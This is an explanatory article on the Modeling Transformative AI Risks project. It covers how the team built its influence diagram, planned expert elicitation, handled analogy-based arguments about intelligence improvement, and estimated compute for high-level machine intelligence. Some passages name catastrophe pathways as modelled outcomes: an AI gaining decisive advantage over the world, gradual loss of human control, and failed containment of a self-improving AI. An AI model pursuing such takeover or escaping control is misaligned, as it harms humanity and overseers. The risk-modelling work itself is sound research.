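# How the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project planned and gathered expert inputs

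## What the project set out to build and what it needed from experts

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to lay out the arguments about catastrophe from advanced AI in one connected diagram and use it to calculate the risk. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers often give different reasons for thinking such AI could be disastrous, and other researchers dispute the assumptions behind those reasons. The MTAIR team gave each disputed claim its own box and drew arrows to show which claims affect which others. Once the boxes held probabilities, software could calculate how likely a catastrophe would be if those probabilities were right.

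Most of the probabilities would have to come from people, because most of the boxes concern things that have not happened yet. The usual way to get such probabilities is expert elicitation, a structured method for collecting judgments from people with relevant knowledge. The team published its diagram in 2021 and a report on it in 2022. It also designed an elicitation task and tested it internally. No formal elicitation of outside experts for the whole diagram has been published.

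### From a map of disagreements to a funded project

MTAIR grew out of an earlier and much simpler diagram. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019) collected what they called key hypotheses or cruxes, which are claims where changing your mind would change your conclusion in a wider disagreement. Each box in the diagram contained a question, such as whether a collection of separate AI systems is more competent than a single integrated system with the same resources, or whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. Arrows labelled yes, no or defer led from each question to the arguments and research approaches that each answer favoured.

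The map did not include probabilities. Cottier and Shah warned that its arrows stood for "flows of evidence or soft relations" rather than strict implication, and they left out premises that most people in AI safety already accepted. In the comments, a reader pointed out that the map covered accidents but not deliberate misuse, and that it had no box for human factors such as whether AI developers will be careful by default. One of the two authors agreed that this last question was a real crux.

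The MTAIR team wanted to add hypotheses and newer research to this map and make it quantitative. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) paid for the first year, when the project was still called "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" Seven people at APL worked on it, and the other members were volunteers. The leaders were Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, whose doctorate was in public policy and decision theory, and Aryeh Englander of APL. Cottier also joined the team, and Shah gave feedback.

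APL declined to fund a second year. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, then gave Manheim 80,000 dollars to continue the work with a group of researchers, many of whom had no other funding for it. Eth already had a salary from the Future of Humanity Institute, and Englander later had a grant from the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy. Manheim's application, which Oliver Habryka quotes in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), proposed starting with a series of posts on the model. The group would then "continue developing and perform a series of elicitations", asking AI safety experts about the individual uncertainties and how they combine into risk, and would publish the results with an interactive probabilistic model.

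Habryka, who wrote the fund's assessment, felt the project was "quite high-level and vague", which was more worrying than usual because the team was so large. Habryka's best guess was that the grant would mostly buy promising researchers time to think about AI risk in a fairly unconstrained way. Eth was a guest manager at the fund that round and took no part in the vote.

The team began publishing in August 2021. Seven posts introduced the model and went through its parts, and an eighth discussed elicitation. Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the page that gathers the posts, described community feedback as "a form of expert engagement / elicitation". This uses "elicitation" loosely. Comments are good for finding missing or badly worded boxes in the model, but they come from whoever replies and rarely give probabilities. While the posts were still appearing, Englander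 wrote in a comment on one of them that the team had not yet reached the formal elicitation or much of the quantitative part.

In June 2022, seven project members brought the material together in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, a report based on a literature review and "engagement with experts". By then the model existed as software that could take probability estimates as inputs. Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study by Lumina, the company that makes the software, treats quantification as a separate second phase. It lists Englander and two Lumina executives among the people continuing the work. That phase produced a smaller model in 2023, which reused estimates that experts had already given elsewhere.

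### The plan, and how to read the diagram

The team planned to build a qualitative map and then turn it into a quantitative model. In the map, blue nodes (boxes) stood for disputed claims, green nodes for technical or governance research that might help, and red nodes for catastrophes. The model would use data where it existed and experts' judgments elsewhere. It would give rough probabilities, such as the probability that transformative AI arrives by a given date or that a given safety approach prevents a catastrophe. Users who disagreed with the experts could enter different numbers and see what changed. The team also hoped to use the model for decisions, for instance to see how the value of one line of safety research changes if hardware progress speeds up. When the first post came out, the quantitative model was still mostly a plan.

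*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) set a precedent for stopping after the first part. It presents a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an outcome and branches down through the combinations of events that could cause it. In this tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions to hold at once, including that people build an AI able to improve itself and that attempts to contain it fail. Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the six conditions, because many of the parameters were highly uncertain and quantifying them rigorously would have taken significant research. They still expected the diagram to help people communicate and to suggest where to intervene. Both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which the MTAIR team later consulted.

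Barrett and Baum combined their fault tree with influence diagrams, which MTAIR also relied on. An influence diagram shows which quantities affect the estimates of others. It is built on a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables connected by arrows, with a probability rule for each variable. The influence diagram adds decision nodes for choices someone can make. In MTAIR's overview diagram, the choice is what kind of research to fund.

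The team built the diagrams in Analytica, Lumina's modelling software. An oval or a rounded rectangle with an ordinary outline is a variable node, which represents a hypothesis, a crux or some other quantity of interest. A rounded rectangle with a bold outline is a module, a sub-model that opens to show the nodes inside. Small squares are logical gates. An AND gate is true only if all its inputs are true, an OR gate is true if at least one input is true, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A node with an italic name is an alias, a copy of a node located elsewhere in the model. The free edition of Analytica allows at most 100 variables or other objects. The team told readers they would need the expensive licensed version to edit the full model, so it probably had more than 100 objects.

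An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the probability you should give the second. Sometimes this is because the first causes the second, but often it isn't. For example, how readily evolution produced human intelligence is evidence about how hard it will be for engineers to build a machine equivalent, so it warrants an arrow even though it doesn't cause that difficulty. The arrows never form a loop, which keeps the calculation simple but means the model handles feedback badly. The team noted, for instance, that early AI might raise economic output, which would pay for more AI, and that the model did not capture this.

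The inputs on the left of the top-level diagram are progress in hardware, AI methods and neuroscience; competition between developers; and analogies with things like human evolution. These lead to the ways advanced AI might arrive and develop, and then to two kinds of disaster at the lower right. In one, a single AI system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and causes an existential catastrophe. In the other, humans lose control gradually, without anyone seizing power.

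Almost everything in the diagram depends on when and how AI reaches a certain level of capability, so the team had to define that level. It chose "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which it defined as machines that, singly or together, can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do, or can learn to do them quickly by human standards. Because those tasks include the work of managers, scientists and startup founders, the definition covers social skill and the ability to handle messy physical situations. The team avoided "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "human-level machine intelligence" and "transformative AI" because many people take those terms to imply disputed assumptions about intelligence or the form advanced AI will take.

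Because the HLMI definition includes the words "singly or together", a large collection of specialised programs qualifies if between them they cover the work. An expert who expects such a collection and an expert who expects one general machine can therefore both, at least in principle, answer a question about when HLMI will arrive. Cottier and Shah had instead defined AGI as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, and they needed a separate box for whether that system would be a unified agent or something more like a collection of services.

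### Filling in the numbers

Once the diagram and definitions are ready, the standard next step is what can be called node-by-node elicitation. The modeller shows the experts the structure and revises it until they accept it. The experts then give a probability, or a distribution over possible values, for each node. The modeller combines their answers, perhaps by averaging them node by node, and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer follows the arrows from the inputs to the outcome, drawing a random value for every node from its distribution. After thousands of runs, the share that end in catastrophe is the model's estimate of its probability. The MTAIR team described this procedure but postponed it because they preferred to study first how experts understood the concepts.

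In an invented example, two yes-or-no parents, "HLMI acts as an agent with goals" and "HLMI can feasibly redesign itself", have arrows to one child, "AI capabilities take off very fast". An expert gives the first parent a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.5, and sees no connection between them. For the child, the expert has to give a separate probability for each combination of the parents' values. All the numbers below are illustrative.

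| Acts as an agent | Can redesign itself | Probability of this combination | Probability of fast takeoff, given the combination | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| yes | no | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| no | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| no | no | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, so this expert's answers imply a 20% chance of a very fast takeoff. In a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 runs, about 2,000 would have a very fast takeoff. If a second expert gave the same answers except for 0.90 in the top row, the total would rise to 0.35. The method's main attraction for a field full of tangled disputes is that the two experts would know exactly which question they disagree about.

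Averaging experts' answers at each node of a model can produce a result far from what any of them believes. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that catastrophe can happen only after a fast takeoff. One expert gives the takeoff a probability of 0.9 and catastrophe after it 0.1. Another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both therefore believe that the chance of catastrophe is 9%. If the modeller averages their answers at each node, both nodes become 0.5 and the model gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. Running each expert's answers through the model separately and averaging the results gives 9%.

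Several established protocols govern how a group of experts arrives at its numbers. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see controlled feedback from the group between rounds. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator leads a discussion towards consensus, and the experts give estimates only afterwards. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert makes a private estimate, discusses it with the others and revises it in private, and the organisers then combine the final answers mathematically. All three protocols take a lot of time, even for a handful of quantities.

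And a network rarely needs only a handful. Drury and colleagues give the number of judgments for one child node as

$$N = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n)\,(s_c - 1),$$

where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the numbers of possible states of its $n$ parents and $s_c$ is the number of states of the child. The last factor is one less than $s_c$ because the probabilities in each row must add up to one. For two yes-or-no parents and a yes-or-no child this comes to $2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4$, as in the table. With $k$ such parents it is $2^k$: 8 judgments for three parents, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Adding one more yes-or-no consideration to a node always doubles the work for that node.

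The network still needs far fewer numbers than a model with no structure. Lecture slides for the National University of Singapore's *CS 3243* (2004) include a textbook example about a burglar alarm, with five yes-or-no variables. The network needs 10 numbers, while a table of every combination would need 31. The network's total grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, as long as no node has many parents.

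The total is still large for a model like MTAIR's. One with 100 yes-or-no nodes, each with three yes-or-no parents, would require 800 judgments from each expert. At three minutes per judgment, that takes 40 hours, or about 80 if a second round takes as long as the first. With five parents per node, the first round alone takes 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. These figures are illustrative, and MTAIR's real burden would have differed. Its logical gates need no judgments because their outputs follow from their inputs, and the software computes some other nodes by formula. Nodes with a continuous range, such as a date or a cost, need distributions, so this count does not cover them. Even so, few leading AI researchers would spend a full week on a questionnaire.

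Some of the judgments are also strange. An expert who is sure that HLMI will act as an agent must still estimate how likely a fast takeoff would be if it did not. When a node has five parents, most of the 32 rows in its table describe situations the expert has never thought about.

The load on experts builds up quickly. In *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*, Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021) describe a node for household food security that had only three parents and four categories, yet its table had 48 entries. In theory 36 would have been enough, but the researchers asked for medians, which need not add up to one, so each expert needed to supply all 48, each with a 90% interval. Counting both ends of the intervals, each expert had to give 144 numbers for one node. Barons and colleagues warn that too heavy a load leads to hasty and indefensible answers. They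 also describe an experiment by Hassall and colleagues (2019), who computed draft tables from a few simple answers and let users correct them. Users changed little, partly because the number of remaining tables daunted them, so a completed table is weak evidence that anyone thought about every row.

Modellers in other fields sometimes manage without data. In a review of environmental risk models that Drury and colleagues cite, 18 of the 69 networks that gave a source for their numbers relied on expert judgment without learning from data. Modellers can also ask experts for less by having them fill in only the best and worst rows of a table and say how much weight each parent carries, then using a formula to fill in the rest. Barons and colleagues tested one such method, InterBeta, on two sets of tables that experts had completed in full, and its results came close to the experts' own entries.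 In *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025) compared InterBeta with two other methods and several extensions, and found that the version with parent weights performed best.

Such formulas work best when each parent pushes the child steadily in one direction. In the takeoff example, the extreme rows are 0.40 and 0.05, so the simplest linear formula would make the two middle rows add up to 0.45, whatever the weights. The invented expert's middle rows add up to only 0.30, because that expert thinks an agent that can redesign itself is much more dangerous than either property alone would suggest. A modeller who suspects such an interaction still has to ask the expert for the middle rows.

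## The questions about how hard intelligence is to improve

The MTAIR model and the 2022 report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, both start with the material in a module called "Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence". The module deals with an old dispute about what happens once machines get close to human ability. If the next improvement takes little extra work, a system far above the level of HLMI could soon follow one at that level. If each improvement takes much more work than the last, progress will be slower and people will have more time to notice problems.

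In 2021 nobody had seen a machine get close to HLMI, so people on both sides argued mostly by analogy. Many of the module's arguments go back to a long exchange between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a rapid increase in an AI's abilities. Issa Rice and Sammy Martin wrote the MTAIR post on the module. It drew 11 comments, more than any other post on Manheim's page for the series, and several concerned the wording of the nodes.

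### The four questions at the end

Everything in the module leads to four output nodes, which other modules then use:

- Are small ("marginal") improvements in intelligence difficult at around the level of HLMI?
- Do they become strongly more difficult beyond that level? The team took "strongly" to mean exponentially or faster.
- Is there an upper limit to intelligence not far above the human level?
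- Does further progress depend mainly on how much intelligence is already available, or on some outside factor such as the time it takes to run experiments?

If improvements are difficult around HLMI, HLMI is unlikely to arrive in a sudden burst. If they get much harder after it, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace, is also unlikely. The team found that many accounts of AI takeoff depended mainly on these two questions. Hanson once gave a rough estimate in which twenty deep insights each doubled a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply it by about a million ($2^{20}$), which he thought would still fall far short of what a takeoff needs.

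The team's threshold for "strongly" leaves a wide middle ground. *Why Do People Think Intelligence Will Be Easy*, a forum essay, calls intelligence "easy" if the returns on further investment hold steady or diminish at less than a linear rate. An expert who believes that the work needed for each step grows with the square of the level already reached would answer no to the MTAIR question, because a square grows more slowly than an exponential. But that expert probably wouldn't call intelligence easy in the essay's sense. The essay leans towards returns that diminish faster than linearly, so some people may well hold views in this middle ground.

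The third and fourth questions cover reasons progress might stall however clever the machines are. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that intelligence develops together with a body and an environment, so improving the brain alone is like speeding up the conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. Ben Garfinkel, who gave the team feedback, makes the milder point that there is no single task called "science" for an AI to speed up. Producing better computer chips, for example, involves designing the chips, designing and building factories, and finding materials. The team added that the limits could be purely digital, since if you ran a simulated brain a million times faster, every computer it used would seem a million times slower.

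Experts can easily answer these last two questions backwards. The team named the fourth node "Previous intelligence is a bottleneck". A yes means that smarter AI speeds up progress, which makes an explosion more likely, but the team also listed this node among the common reasons for doubting an explosion. It worded the third question in two opposite ways, once as whether the limit lies close to the human level and once as whether it lies far above HLMI. An expert who gives one version 0.2 should give the other about 0.8. An expert who misreads the direction can introduce as large an error into the result as one who has no idea of the answer.

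### Five analogies and some general priors

The evidence for the first two questions comes from human evolution, machine learning, human culture, the history of AI and the human brain. Each contains an example of intelligence, or of intelligence developing, that might resemble HLMI.

The team took two claims from human evolution. The first is that after the split from chimpanzees, our ancestors did not face hugely more pressure to be intelligent than earlier primates did. Their intelligence seems to have risen much faster, so if the pressure stayed about the same, improvements can't have become much harder to find. The second is that the growth of intelligence sped up on the way to *Homo sapiens*, which would be less likely if improvements had rapidly become harder. The team noted that AI doesn't match this history in one respect, since language came very late in human evolution but AI systems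 began learning it much earlier in their development.

In machine learning, some people took AlphaGo, a program that beat top players at the board game Go, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as evidence that improvements are easy. A broader claim is that the success of neural networks shows that general intelligence needs only fairly simple algorithms. Hanson proposed a test based on citations. If the field advanced in sudden leaps, a few breakthrough papers should collect an unusually large share of them, so an ordinary spread would suggest that improvements are hard.

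Yudkowsky argues from human culture that the scientific method was a single organisational idea that suddenly gave people much more control over nature. Human science also has handicaps that AI wouldn't share. Researchers have to communicate in slow, imprecise language, and a large organisation isn't proportionately smarter than its members. AI could therefore make some easy gains. But even weak AI systems are free of these limits, so they may make those gains long before HLMI.

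The main claim from the history of AI is the "bitter lesson", which the computer scientist Rich Sutton described in 2019. The lesson is that over 70 years, general methods that exploit more computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Chess programs that search enormous numbers of moves are one example.

The evidence about the brain is more mixed. The human genome is small, which suggests a simple design. Parts of the brain can also take on new work, as when scientists rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to a region that normally handles hearing. On the other hand, regions with particular functions sit in the same places in different people, which counts against a single uniform algorithm. People with the same basic brain design differ a lot in scientific ability, and stimulants sometimes improve thinking. Both suggest that small changes could still improve the brain.

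Alongside the analogies, the team included broad beliefs that it called general priors. These include beliefs about whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea, whether animal species can sensibly be compared by it, and whether things other than intelligence strongly limit what an agent can do. These beliefs matter most for the upper-limit question. In the model, an expert who thinks there is no general scale for comparing minds is more likely to say that there is a practical limit near the human level.

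That link looks weak. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence isn't a unified capacity and that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman performance in others. Someone with this view would reject the common scale but could still expect machines to far surpass humans in many kinds of work.

### From an argument to a node

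To write the nodes, the team looked for claims in the literature, restated them in its own terms and asked what underlying belief would explain the disagreement. The clearest case is the debate about evolution. As the team reads the debate, Yudkowsky sees human evolution as a massive gain in capability under constant optimisation, and expects AI to make a discontinuous jump, probably concentrated in one place. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doesn't see evolution that way and expects continuous progress. The team supposed that each man's view of evolution was connected to his forecast by an unstated belief about how hard marginal improvements are at HLMI and beyond.

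This lets a single node take evidence from all five areas. But the team inferred the underlying belief, and such inferences can be wrong, as another one about Christiano shows. Christiano has called it implausible that a few key insights will make progress fall into place. The team modelled this as a claim that improvements at HLMI are difficult, because if they are difficult, a few insights won't be enough. But someone could doubt that a few insights will be enough and still expect improvement to be easy, with steady gains from more computing power and no key insights at all. The bitter lesson supports this view, and the team counted it as evidence that improvement is easy.

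Another node began with a tweet in which Yudkowsky commented on GPT-3 writing a working app from a short prompt. In the team's restatement, GPT-3 could do this even though nobody had built a representation of app-writing into it, so capability and generality must grow very fast with computing power or minor improvements to algorithms. A reader thought the tweet was instead about Hanson's expectation that the source code of advanced AI would be immensely complex, with many projects trading modules and ideas. On this reading, Yudkowsky was pointing out that one fairly simple program had learned many different skills.

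The team agreed that this was the literal claim. The rest of its reasoning was that if HLMI also starts as a small model and gains abilities as it takes in data, improvements will be easy at that level too. An expert can agree with everything the tweet says about GPT-3 and still reject the step to HLMI, so agreement with the tweet is not an answer to the node.

The comments also changed the content of the module. A team member added a claim that the post had left out, that the human brain looks like a scaled-up version of a more generic mammal or primate brain. The next post in the series already relied on this claim. Another reader objected that the small genome sets only a high upper bound on the complexity of the brain's design, because the environment can supply much of the information. The team replied that it wasn't endorsing the genome argument and had included it only as a possible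 crux.

### Separating truth from relevance

An analogy can be accurate without being informative about AI. *Against Most AI Risk Analogies* argues that people keep mistaking analogies for arguments, which gives the false impression that there is a credible model behind them. The MTAIR team tried to handle this problem with a naive Bayes classifier, a standard formula that uses a list of clues to estimate which of several situations is most likely. For the first output, the situations are that improvements are "easy" or "hard", and the clues are the claims from the five areas.

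For each claim, the classifier uses an estimate of how likely the claim would be to be true if improvements were easy, and another of how likely it would be if they were hard. If the two estimates are equal, the claim doesn't affect the result, however certain it is. The probability that the claim is actually true is a separate input.

Take the claim that intelligence sped up during human evolution, with invented numbers. Before considering it, an expert thinks "easy" and "hard" equally likely. The expert gives the claim a probability of 0.6 if improvements are easy and 0.4 if they are hard. If the claim is true, Bayes' rule gives

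$$P(\text{easy} \mid \text{true}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6.$$

If the claim is false, the relevant likelihoods are $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, so the probability of "easy" falls to 0.4. Suppose that the fossil evidence makes the claim 80% likely to be true. Weighting the two results by this probability gives

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56.$$

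So a claim that is 80% likely to be true moves this expert only from 50% to 56%. Proving it beyond doubt would raise that only to 60%. Better knowledge of the claim's relevance could matter much more. With likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, the same 80% claim would move the expert to 68%.

The modeller has to ask for both likelihoods, because their ratio isn't enough. With likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.6, the ratio is still 1.5, so a true claim again gives 0.6. But a false claim now gives 0.2, because the claim was expected to hold in both worlds, especially the easy one. The combined answer drops from 0.56 to 0.52.

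The team was often much more confident about the claims themselves than about their relevance. To find out whether the growth of our ancestors' intelligence sped up, one can review the literature or ask a specialist in human evolution, who doesn't need an opinion about AI. Estimating the likelihoods requires someone who has thought about how AI systems improve. Even that person would have to judge how likely it is that our ancestors' intelligence would have grown faster over time if improvements were easy at the level of HLMI, and nobody has a track record on questions like this. The starting odds are also hard to estimate, because they should leave out the five analogies, but almost anyone qualified to give them has already heard the analogies and may count them twice.

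The classifier saves a lot of work. The post describes about a dozen claims. If twelve yes-or-no claims led straight into one yes-or-no output, its full probability table would need $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ numbers. The classifier would need two likelihoods for each claim and one starting probability, or 25 numbers in total. The team used the same method for the second output, which would take another 25.

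### When the analogies share evidence

This saving depends on the strong assumption that, once you know whether improvements are easy or hard, learning that one claim is true tells you nothing about the others. *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* describes the same trade-off in programs that sort documents into categories, where "severe assumptions" make the method fast but harm its results. For example, "San" and "Francisco" usually appear together, so a program that treats them as independent clues counts much of the same evidence twice.

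Several of MTAIR's claims overlap like this. The success of large neural networks belongs to the machine-learning area, but it is also part of the recent history behind the bitter lesson. If the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, that would help explain why human intelligence could rise so fast, which connects the brain and evolution claims. Yudkowsky supplied arguments in four of the five areas, and an expert who shares his general outlook may accept many of them for that reason.

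The effect on the result can be large. Suppose five claims all have the numbers from the first example. If all five are true, each multiplies the odds of "easy" by 1.5, giving odds of about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.88. If each is independently 80% likely to be true, averaging over all the combinations gives about 0.75. But if the five claims are one fact stated in five ways, the right answer is still 0.56.

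A modeller can correct for the worst overlaps without going back to the full table. For two connected claims, the expert can say how likely the second would be if the first were true and if it were false, separately for the easy and hard worlds. The pair then needs six likelihoods instead of the naive version's four. The expert would still have to say which pairs are connected, and twelve claims make 66 pairs.

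### Which machine learning?

The machine-learning claims fed into a node called "ML exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements". One reader thought this name missed the real disagreement, and suggested asking whether there is one big insight, or a handful, that leads to HLMI and beyond, and whether it has happened yet. People who believe in such an insight are more likely than others to expect a fast takeoff, but they disagree about the node. Those who think the insight has already happened will say that today's machine learning shows easy improvements, while those who think it is still to come will see today's methods as a dead end.

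The team mostly agreed and said that later posts would cover breakthroughs in more detail. It had avoided naming the node after a breakthrough because some people expect a jump without one. They use the term "missing gear" for a minor change, such as adjusting a setting in the training procedure, that produces a massive gain in ability.

The reader then suggested at least specifying whether "ML" meant today's algorithms, the algorithms that HLMI will use or all machine learning. The team's closest answer came in the exchange about GPT-3, where it said it was interested in a general property: whether something is a simple model that learns from data or a complex collection of modules. It left the question of whether HLMI will resemble current machine learning to the next post. This explains what the team had in mind, but an expert who sees only the node's name would still have to guess what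 "ML" means.

An expert's guess about which algorithms the node refers to can change the result. An expert who expects the big insight to come later might give the node 0.1 if it means today's algorithms and 0.9 if it means the ones HLMI will use. With even starting odds and likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, the first reading gives a 42% chance that improvements are easy at HLMI, and the second gives 58%. The second reading is also almost the same question as the output, so it can't serve as separate evidence for it. Today's algorithms are therefore the more usable reading, but under that reading this expert's answer pushes the model towards "hard", even though the expert expects improvements to become easy once the insight arrives.

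## The numbers used to forecast when advanced AI arrives

An expert's view of how hard intelligence is to improve also affects the next part of the MTAIR model, which estimates when HLMI will arrive and what kind of system it will be. The date determines how long safety researchers have to work, and the kind of system affects which of their work will be relevant. Of the parts the team published in 2021, this one is the most quantitative. It has formulas and a few worked figures, while the others mostly describe which claims bear on which. *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, a short announcement by Daniel Eth (2021), calls the hardware side "relatively straightforward" and gives most of its space to progress in AI itself.

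The team's figures from 2021 were modelling sketches of how a calculation could run once someone had settled the inputs, and they are not current forecasts.

### How much computing power a project could buy

The hardware module estimates how much computing power, or "compute", a single HLMI project could get in each year:

$$\text{available compute} = \frac{\text{project budget}}{\text{cost per unit of compute}}$$

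The budget starts in 2021 at the cost of the most expensive AI project to date. Spending on the largest projects had been rising quickly, and one input sets how many more years that rapid growth continues. After that, the budget grows with the world economy unless there is a race. The team assumed that if companies raced to HLMI, the budget would reach the same share of world output as technology firms' research budgets. A large government project would get about 1% of the richest country's output, similar to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The team left out budget cuts because it expected them to be reversed before HLMI arrived.

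On the cost side, the team used "Moore's law" loosely, to mean roughly exponential growth in the compute that a dollar buys while engineers keep improving ordinary flat silicon chips. The inputs are the growth rate, the year in which this growth ends, the growth rate afterwards and a yearly chance that the later growth stops too. The model also includes a physical ceiling based on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This ceiling holds unless engineers can get around it with reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. Some forecasters expect growth after Moore's law to be at least as fast as before, while others expect a near plateau.

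In the comments, a project member said that experts probably had a more complex picture of hardware than a node for the year Moore's law ends could capture. The commenter wasn't sure that this mattered for anyone's timeline, and asked to hear from people who expected AGI by 2050 because they thought Moore's law would end before 2030, but who would expect it by 2035 if Moore's law continued. The reply was that few people would put it like that, but some do expect strong growth for some years and then growth less than a fifth as fast. If hardware is the bottleneck for such a person, a difference of several years in the end date could change the forecast a lot.

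A calculation with invented numbers supports the reply. Suppose HLMI needs 100 times the compute a project can buy today, and budgets stay flat. Compute per dollar grows tenfold each decade until Moore's law ends, and tenfold every 50 years after that. The project then gets enough compute in 40 years if Moore's law lasts another 15 years, but in 60 years if it lasts only another 10. So for this expert, the end date is one of the most important numbers in the model. It may also be hard to give. Someone who expects Moore's law to fade gradually between 2025 and 2040 has no single year to enter, and two people with this view could enter dates 15 years apart.

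### How much computing power HLMI would need

The team modelled seven routes to HLMI separately. One is deep learning, the training of large neural networks, with only business-as-usual improvements. Another uses evolutionary algorithms, ranging from today's versions to a full simulation of evolution. A hybrid route combines statistical learning with hand-designed symbolic methods, and a cognitive-science route draws on research into how people think and learn. One route emulates a whole brain, while another, "neuromorphic" AI, uses the brain's low-level processes in a system with a different overall design. The last route covers all other methods, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

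A route generally succeeds as soon as both its hardware and software are ready. Brain emulation must also overcome legal and social barriers, since many people find the idea disturbing and may not want to fund it.

For the hardware requirement, the team used "anchors", which are estimates of the compute needed to train HLMI that start from some analogy. It took four of its five anchors, with minor changes, from a draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and added the one based on benchmarks:

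- **Human lifetime:** the compute a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, multiplied by a factor for what evolution has already built into a newborn.
- **Evolution:** the compute-equivalent that evolution used between the first animals with nervous systems and humans, with adjustments for luck and for the shortcuts that engineers could take.
- **Human genome:** the compute needed to train a current type of system with as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the human genome has bytes.
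- **Neural network:** the same calculation, but with the parameter count that a neural network would have if it used about as much compute as the brain.
- **Deep learning extrapolation:** the compute at which deep learning would reach broad human-level ability if current trends on benchmarks continued.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. The team multiplied 86 billion neurons by the compute per neuron per year and by 18 years. If a whole brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second (a round number for illustration), this comes to about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The result still needs the factor for evolution's contribution, which nobody can measure directly. The team suggested estimating it either from how much more slowly AI systems learn than people do or from how inefficient human-made devices tend to be compared with their natural counterparts. If two experts agree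 on the other inputs, which are mostly biological, but one chooses a factor of 10 and the other 1,000, their estimates will differ a hundredfold.

For the evolutionary anchor, Cotra wanted something like an upper bound, while the MTAIR team wanted its best estimate. The team therefore divided evolution's compute by a speed-up factor. Engineers could use smaller populations, select more strongly for intelligence so that fewer generations are needed, and simulate each animal only for the length of a short test. The team also added the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which earlier estimates had ignored. This addition may be small for humans, whose brains are enormous, but it isn't obviously small for worms.

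To adjust for luck, an expert has to estimate how many Earth-like planets get as far as something like a Precambrian jellyfish for each one that produces a technological species. A reader suggested that evolution might have needed less luck than it seems, and so less compute, because other species on Earth may have reached human-level intelligence but lacked the hands or social life needed for technology. A team member thought this very unlikely, and added that reducing the required compute even tenfold would take ten or more such species that were not closely related.

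A much larger disagreement can come from the "effective horizon length", which the genome, neural network and extrapolation anchors all use. This is how long a system has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For the neural network anchor, the team thought plausible values ran from seconds to years, and possibly as long as a human generation. If training compute grows in proportion to the horizon, two experts who agree about everything else, but choose horizons of one second and one year, will differ by a factor of about 32 million in their compute estimates. The team planned to put a wide distribution around each anchor, spread over orders of magnitude, instead of using a single value.

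The requirement also falls over time as algorithms improve. By default, the team extrapolated this improvement from past trends by calendar year. If hardware progress is the main driver of algorithmic progress, the model extrapolates by compute instead. In either case, a race or help from earlier AI systems speeds up the improvement.

### Weighting the anchors

For deep learning, the team weighted and combined the five anchors, and acknowledged that people disagreed about the weights. Lower anchors get more weight if the analogies module suggests that intelligence is easy to improve. The lifetime anchor gets more weight if neuroscience suggests that the brain's design is simple, since a newborn's brain would then depend less on fine-tuning by evolution. The benchmark extrapolation depends heavily on whether a system that matched people on current benchmarks would be HLMI.

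The team called the result a linear combination, but an expert would need to know what is being combined. Suppose one anchor requires $10^{27}$ operations and has a weight of 90%, and another requires $10^{37}$ and has a weight of 10%. The weighted average of the two amounts is about $10^{36}$, so the unlikely anchor almost entirely determines the result. Averaging the exponents instead gives $10^{28}$. If the software picks one anchor in each run, nine runs in ten use $10^{27}$. Averaging the amounts would badly misrepresent an expert whoaimed to set the odds of picking each anchor.

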